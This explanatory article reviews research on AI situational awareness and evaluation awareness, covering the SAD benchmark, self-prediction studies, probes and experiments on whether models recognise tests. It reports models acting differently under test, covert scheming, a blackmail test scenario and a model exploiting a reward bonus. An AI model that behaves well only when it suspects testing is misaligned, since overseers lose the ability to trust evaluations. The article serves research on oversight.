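reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German.

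The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. The version that hadn't been trained on descriptions of Pangolin learned to write very positive reviews but not to earn the bonus, so its reward levelled off just below 1. After 500 training steps, the version trained on the descriptions was writing 88 percent of its reviews in German, and its reward averaged 9.16. It did better because the descriptions led it to write in German often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

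However, none of these experiments tests self-locating knowledge. The prompts call for Pangolin's reply, which a model can work out without taking itself to be Pangolin, just as a novelist can write dialogue for a character. Berglund and colleagues present out-of-context reasoning as a building block of situational awareness and say that even a perfect score would not imply the dangerous kind of situational awareness. They used old models that had never learned to follow instructions, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

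### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a model's tasks in SAD include reporting facts about itself, recognising text it has written, identifying the context it is running in, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. The invented questions below illustrate these tasks and another in which a model predicts its own choices.

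| Task | Invented example | How a model might pass without self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting facts about itself | "Which company trained you?" | Repeating a sentence from fine-tuning |
| Recognising its own text | "Which of these two summaries did you write?" | Picking the one that sounds more like a chatbot |
| Identifying its context | "Did a user write this message, or is it from a test?" | Noticing wording that is common in published tests |
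| Following instructions that depend on self-knowledge | "If you are a person, reply 'blue'. If you are a language model, reply 'green'." | Guessing |
| Predicting its own choices | "If two rules fit this puzzle equally well, which will you follow?" | Naming the rule most models would follow |

According to *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, the factual questions cover details such as the model's name, its number of parameters and the address that programmers use to reach it. The best models, such as Claude 3 Opus, scored only about two-thirds of the maximum. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

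The factual questions are the easiest to pass by rote. A developer can get a model to give its name and maker reliably by training it on thousands of examples in which it does so. The model would learn a false name just as easily, much as van Adrichem and colleagues' model learned to give the year as 2223. A wrong answer is also ambiguous. For example, the developer may never have published the number of parameters or included it in the training data, and a model can hardly count its own parameters.

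Instructions that depend on self-knowledge are harder to follow by rote. In the invented example, the model has to recall, without being asked, that it is a language model, work out which half of the instruction applies, and reply "green" without mentioning the fact. This is close to what Brad Pitt has to do when he reads about the medicine. A model may well have learned the fact from fine-tuning, but by Ngo and colleagues' standard, a supplied fact counts if the model uses it. A tester should include many such instructions with different facts, since a model can easily guess the right reply when there are only two.

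SAD also includes tasks in which a model has to depart from human-written text because the correct answer is different for the model than for the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose a tester asks, "Which could you do more easily this afternoon, carry a box upstairs or read 300 pages in a minute?" Nearly everyone would choose the box. A model that only imitated human text should choose it too, so choosing the reading is evidence that the model is doing more than imitating people.

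But it might still be another kind of imitation. Current training data contain a lot of text by and about chatbots, and a model trained on it can answer as a typical chatbot would. GPT-OSS 120B may have done this when it gave its cutoff as September 2021. The best questions therefore have different correct answers for different models. If one model can process images and another can't, a tester can ask both whether they can and check whether each answers correctly.

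### What the score measures

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of potentially dangerous properties in AI systems, including several of situational awareness. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, how much of the property it covered, and whether the results would carry over to real use. SAD got the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on all three criteria.

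Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) are moderately correlated with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, so SAD may partly measure how capable a model is overall. Some correlation is expected, though, because a model needs to know about machine learning to understand its own situation. A tester could compare pairs of models with similar MMLU scores to see whether the one that scores higher on SAD also makes better use of facts about itself in ordinary work.

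They also object more broadly that most of the positive studies don't separate self-knowledge from memorisation. A model may recognise a public benchmark simply because it saw it in training. They judge the evidence for situational awareness in models up to mid-2025 to be "weakly implausible", largely because models failed the tasks in the study they considered best designed. Stricter scoring changes this verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

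They also count SAD as evidence against situational awareness. The correlation with MMLU doesn't justify this, because doubts about what a test measures make it weaker evidence either way. A score of two-thirds might be a reason to say that models had limited self-knowledge in 2024, but not that they had none.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can't have memorised what it would do in a situation nobody has described before. In SAD, Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested in SAD did only slightly better than chance.

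Also in 2024, Binder and colleagues built a more elaborate test of self-prediction. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about how it would reply to a hypothetical request, such as "What is the second character of your output?" If the request is to name an animal and the model would reply "otter", the right answer is "t". The researchers checked the model's answers by making the same requests in separate conversations.

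An outsider might also predict a model's behaviour, so a model's correct prediction about itself doesn't show that it knows anything about itself that an outsider doesn't. For example, anyone can predict that a model asked for the capital of France will write "Paris". Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. The researchers concluded that the first model had *privileged access*, a way of knowing about itself that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the term using hunger, which you can feel directly but others have to infer from your face or what you say.

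*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models differ in too many ways. Their developers may have trained them on different text, which alone could make it hard for one to predict the other. The paper proposes comparing the model with one that has nearly identical knowledge. The invented figures below illustrate why this matters.

| Who predicts model A's replies (invented example) | Correct predictions |
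|---|---|
| Model A | 60% |
| Model B, from another developer | 45% |
| A near-copy of model A | 59% |

Model A has an advantage of 15 percentage points over model B, but the near-copy has almost the same advantage without access to what happens inside model A. Most of the 15 points must therefore come from similarity rather than privileged access. The paper found this kind of pattern in questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than one would expect from its similarity to other models.

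The comparison with a near-copy may be too strict, however. Identical twins could predict each other's choice of dessert nearly as well as their own by asking themselves what they would like, yet each would still be consulting her own preferences. Similarly, model A might predict its reply by partly working it out, and the near-copy could do the same with nearly the same result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar position. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to the concepts each has learned, but finds no proof in these results that a model is aware of its own processing.

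Newer studies disagree even about the simpler comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on claims about how each behaves. Both got much better at judging new claims about themselves. But each was just as good at judging claims about the other model after training on data about that model, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to its own behaviour. The models had apparently learned facts that any model could learn from the same data.

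*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage with a different method. Models explained their own answers, and a separate model used the explanations to predict how those models would behave. These explanations helped more than ones from outside models, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the advantage might come from a model having access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer. The outside explanations came from different model families, though, so similarity could again account for some of the difference.

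A model can sometimes describe itself correctly from evidence that anyone can see. In one earlier study, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported whether its temperature setting was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested how it did this by asking other models to judge the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting. A model that writes a wild sentence at a low temperature tends to report a high temperature, as a reader would.

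Even without observing itself, a model can also have information about itself that outsiders lack. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices based on random priorities. For example, a model might learn to give a lot of weight to a flat's ceiling height and hardly any to its rent. When asked in a separate conversation, the models could report these priorities with some accuracy. Other models could not work them out from common sense, and their guesses were practically unrelated to the right answers.

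But the fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "I care about ceiling height" along with the habit. The model would then be looking up a description of itself, like someone who knows from a medical record that she is allergic to nuts. To test for this, a tester could change the habit without further training, by intervening on the model's internal activity both while it chooses and while it answers the question. If the model then picks flats for their low rent but still reports that it cares about ceiling height, it is relying on the stored description. If its report changes along with its choices, and a similar intervention that doesn't affect the choices doesn't change the report, the model is probably drawing on the process that makes the choice.

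## Recognising that one is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. A model can know a good deal about its own habits without knowing whether a message comes from a user or a tester. Evaluation awareness matters because developers run tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. If a chatbot refuses to delete a customer's records only when it suspects a test, its test result is a poor guide to what it will do when a real user asks.

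*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four layers: differences in behaviour between test-like and ordinary conditions, statements by the model, its internal activity, and its sensitivity to particular cues. Two of these concern behaviour, so the four layers give three operational definitions of recognising a test. A model can meet or fail to meet each definition for the wrong reason.

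| What counts as recognition | How a model could show it without recognising a test | How a model could recognise a test without showing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that it is probably in a test | Repeating a remark that is common in text about AI testing | Not mentioning it |
| Its internal activity differs between tests and real use | Registering the layout of the prompt | Holding the information in a form that the researchers' method misses |
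| Its behaviour changes when the tester alters signs of a test | Reacting to the new wording | Behaving the same way in both cases |

Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer to start from behaviour, because safety claims are about what a model does and because outsiders can measure it. Their *evaluation differential* is

ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>,

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a model does something under test-like conditions and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it does so under conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model deceives its operators in 5 percent of tests, and the developer considers anything up to 10 percent acceptable. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 percent, and the model fails the standard it seemed to meet.

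An overall average can hide a difference between how a system behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Suppose two chatbots each give medical advice in 200 conversations, 100 that look like tests and 100 that look like ordinary use. One gives careful advice in every conversation that looks like a test and in none of the others, while the other gives careful advice in half of each kind. Both score 50% overall. Most benchmarks are even less informative, because they contain only tests.

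A large differential doesn't show that a model recognised a test, and Vishwarupe and colleagues don't claim that it does. They cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on models that tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question, and one can explain that difference without assuming that the models suspected a test.

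### Sorting transcripts

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it examples and ask. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Some transcripts were chats, and others showed agents working on longer tasks.

Researchers usually report the result as an *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Suppose a model puts the chance of a test at 90, 80 and 40 percent for three tests, and at 60 and 20 percent for two real conversations. It ranks five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If the model added ten points to every estimate, its AUROC wouldn't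 change.

The best model in the 2025 study also scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. It is less clear how this compares with people, because later papers report different human scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports about 0.92, which would put people well ahead of the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.819, which would put them roughly level. The lower figure may cover only the chats, the part of the collection that Nayan and colleagues reused.

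It is easy to score well using only the style of the transcripts. Benchmark questions tend to be complete, neutral in tone and laid out to a fixed pattern, while a real user might type "still wrong, can u fix the 2nd one". A program that counted spelling mistakes and lettered answer options could probably tell many test transcripts from real ones without any notion of a test.

Li and colleagues found another shortcut, which is to judge a session by the style of the model that wrote it. They had six models each rate how much real coding sessions from all six looked like real use. Every judge gave the highest ratings to Claude Opus 4.5's sessions. The model that wrote a session accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, though it should have made no difference because all the sessions were real. If a tester takes the real conversations mostly from Claude and the tests mostly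 from GPT models, a judge can tell them apart more accurately by recognising Claude's style.

They built a new collection of 746 transcripts, drawn from recent benchmarks and more varied real use, and tested 12 models on it. AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. Smaller open models are weaker. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on the 2025 chats, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions helped more than making it larger.

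A model that can classify a transcript as a test when asked may not notice unprompted that it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, reasoning that a model that can't tell tests from ordinary use when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model understands the question and answers honestly.

The second assumption is doubtful even for recent models. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two work-related benchmarks, it almost never classified them as tests if asked about the motivation behind them, but nearly always did if asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks that somebody needed done. Li and colleagues now use a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best few of 20 questions for each model, and check the choice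 on transcripts they held back.

### Questions that hid the ability

Stages-Oversight, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, shows how much wording can mislead a tester. It has 200 prompts from real users and 200 from published tests, each with a yes-or-no question about whether the model would see such a prompt in testing. Most leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

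When a researcher had GPT-4o mini explain its answers, it had often misread the question, so the models' answers may not show that they couldn't tell tests from real use. The wording varied, and some versions asked only indirectly whether the model was being tested. If asked "Might your developers examine your answer to this?" (an invented example), a model could reasonably say yes about a real user's message too, because companies do review conversations.

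The answer "yes" also always meant "test". A model that answers yes to everything gets half the prompts right, so a habit of agreeing can't raise its score above chance, but it can hide an ability to tell tests from real messages. Suppose a model assigns every test at least an 80 percent probability of being a test, and every real message a probability between 60 and 75 percent. Its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every test above every real message, but if it answers yes whenever the probability is above 50 percent, its accuracy is 50 percent.

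The researcher made two revised versions to find out what had gone wrong. In the first, the researcher asked directly whether the prompt was an evaluation prompt rather than a deployment prompt (one from real use), swapping the two terms at random. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat chance on this version, but older models still didn't. The prompts were the same, so the original questions must have hidden at least part of the ability.

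In the second version, a model must act on whether a prompt is a test or real, without being asked which it is. For example, the system prompt might tell it to reply in English to a test prompt and in German to a real one. Models strongly tend to reply in the user's language, so 50 percent is the wrong baseline. A control condition made the choice of language depend on an imaginary coin toss instead, to measure how often each model would give the required reply by default.

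GPT-4o didn't beat its control on this task, although it had passed the direct version. Claude 3 Sonnet failed the direct version but beat its control, both here and on a task that used a set phrase instead of a language. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on all the revised tasks. A model can evidently identify test prompts when asked and still fail to act on that information. Claude 3 Sonnet's result is harder to explain, but it shows that a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't rule out a difference in behaviour.

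Rewording also lowers some newer models' accuracy. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased the Stages-Oversight prompts, and even a neutral paraphrase significantly lowered accuracy for 13 of 36 models. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent under the rewrites. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score about 50 percent, so unless many of Gemma's replies were unusable, its answers still reflected some difference between the groups, but in reverse.

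### What models say and what their activity shows

Models sometimes suggest, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place sentence in a long document and suggested that someone had "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The suggestion was correct, but a model imitating what a person would write might have produced the same remark. Such remarks are evidence of recognition only if the model makes them more often in tests than in real use.

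Models vary widely in how often they mention that they may be being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussing this possibility in up to a third of runs of some tests. Li and colleagues report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote a rate of about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5 percent in every condition. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Models that don't reason in writing rarely mention tests, but that may only be because they have no written reasoning in which to do so.

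Researchers therefore also look for recognition that a model doesn't state, using a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They record this activity as numbers while the model reads prompts known to come from tests or from real use, find a weighted combination of the numbers that separates the two groups, and try it on new prompts. If the probe succeeds, the activity differs between the groups, but the result doesn't show what the difference is or whether the model uses it.

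*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports probes with AUROCs of up to 0.829 on Stages-Oversight, the material on which models had seemed to be guessing. One probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that used only the number of special characters. Neither of these shortcuts alone explains the probe's score, but others still could.

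Anthropic has a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary text instead of giving a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's activity, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A closer reconstruction implies a better description.

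| Material | Descriptions that indicate awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Test of whether the model does damage while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

These figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), and Vishwarupe and colleagues repeat them accurately. In the test of damaging actions, Claude never said it suspected a test. In another test, where it could blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had written nothing like this.

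The low rate for real conversations shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But Anthropic compared coding tasks with general conversations on Claude.ai, and real coding sessions would be a closer match. If the method also indicated awareness in 20 percent of those, most of the 26 percent would be a reaction to programming problems. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include made-up details of the conversation. The copy that writes them was presumably also trained on text about AI tests, so it might add a suspicion that isn't in the activity.

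Probes and models' statements do not seem to measure the same recognition of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found almost no agreement between them about which prompts trigger it. They built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and one telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Each probe separated real chats from an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. Another model then rated how clearly the responses to the honesty test showed awareness of a test. The correlation between the probe scores and these ratings never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random direction in place of the probe.

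But the comparison was hard to pass. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no awareness, and when about 95 percent of ratings are zero, even a perfect relationship can't produce a correlation much above 0.4. All the prompts also came from one test, so the probe had to detect differences in how test-like they were. Heidari and colleagues did find a causal link. When they pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side while it was writing, it mentioned tests more often.

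### Layout or purpose

Probes are open to the same objection as the transcript studies. If all the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and all the real ones are casual requests, a probe may detect the multiple-choice format rather than the test. Devbunova checked this on Llama 3.1 8B by separating a prompt's format from whether it came from a test or real use. She had a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, and took casually worded test prompts from the opening lines of a conversational test. She also matched the lengths of the main test and real-use prompts.

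| Prompts flagged as tests | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in casual format | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe, trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests, tracked the format almost perfectly. It flagged almost none of the real requests that Devbunova had rewritten in an academic tone, so it wasn't reacting to formal language. A tester who saw only the first and third rows would have reported near-perfect detection of tests.

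Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the real distinction if its training breaks the link between format and origin. The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the casual test material came from a single dataset and the probe was trained on other examples from it. The probe could have learned the style of those conversations. A better check would use a casual test from a source that was not in the probe's training data.

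It is also debatable whether the 94.5 percent are all mistakes. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help by writing a multiple-choice question, so a person shown such a prompt would probably call it a test too. Format is a legitimate clue, but a model that relies on it alone will miss any test that looks like an ordinary request.

Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models' own answers depend on format in the same way. The best AUROC on these prompts was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chats to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so layout apparently accounted for much of their earlier success.

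Rewording affected their probes less. A probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded Stages-Oversight prompts, where Gemma's answers had gone wrong. Nayan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the difference between testing and use regardless of format. But the probe could partly be detecting topics, which paraphrasing doesn't change. One source of the test prompts contains questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, which few users mention.

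Across the models tested, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant. A model that is good at sorting transcripts into tests and real use doesn't necessarily have a strong internal signal for the distinction, or stay accurate when a transcript's format doesn't match its origin. A single "awareness score" would therefore depend mostly on which measure the tester chose.

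### Changing the cues

To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, a tester has to change the signs of a test and keep the task the same. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, sometimes with an added remark. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of requests without a remark, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Since both remarks reduced compliance by a similar amount, the models may have become more careful because the remarks suggested that more was at stake, rather than because they knew about a test.

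*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. To check whether models were already treating the prompts as a test, the study added a remark telling them that each prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost disappeared, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversed. The paper argues that the remark would have changed nothing if the models had already known they were being tested. This is reasonable, but a model might have had a vague suspicion that the remark turned into certainty. The remark might also have hinted at what the testers were looking for.

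Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on models that OpenAI had trained not to *scheme*, that is, not to act covertly against the wishes of the people in charge. After the training, the models acted covertly less often but also showed more awareness of their situation, so they might have become more trustworthy or got better at spotting the tests. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

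Changing the model's reasoning within the same scenarios gives stronger evidence than a correlation. A model might mention tests mostly in scenarios that are crude and therefore easy to handle well. The mentions and the good behaviour would then go together without one causing the other. Keeping the scenarios the same rules out that explanation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement depended at least partly on awareness of the test.

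How large that part is requires a comparison with the model before training, as in this invented example.

| Runs with covert behaviour (invented example) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning left alone | 20% | 5% |
| Reasoning about tests suppressed | 22% | 12% |

Training reduces covert behaviour by 15 percentage points when reasoning about tests is left alone and by 10 when it is suppressed, so about a third of the improvement depends on it. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might attribute 7 of the 15 points, or nearly half, to that reasoning.

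Even the full table wouldn't show the rate of covert behaviour in ordinary use. The test scenario is still artificial after the suspicion is removed, and it may offer many more opportunities for covert behaviour than ordinary use does. Suppressing the written reasoning may also leave unspoken recognition in place, so the experiment could underestimate its effect.

Editing a model's text to remove one sign of a test can introduce another, because the model may notice the edit. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models can tell, more often than chance, when someone has inserted or changed text in their earlier replies. Researchers can check for this effect by making equally large edits that have nothing to do with testing.

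Other results on how recognising a test affects behaviour are mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests, while *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that found little effect on behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded more often, and pushing it towards "deployment" made the model safer. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. Recognising a test evidently doesn't always make a model behave better, so testers can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured rate.

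### How developers handle it

Some developers now measure evaluation awareness alongside the behaviour they are testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, includes evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 also reports that altering the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness changed how the model behaved in safety tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model talked about being tested so often that the evaluator didn't trust its own results.

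Another approach is to build tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI removed the last reply from each conversation and had the model under test write a new one. The user's messages are genuine, but another model may have written the earlier replies. Li and colleagues tried removing and rewriting as many as nine messages, and judges still rated the conversations differently depending on which model had originally taken part. They recommend starting from conversations with the same family of models, which a developer can do only once people are using a model from that family.
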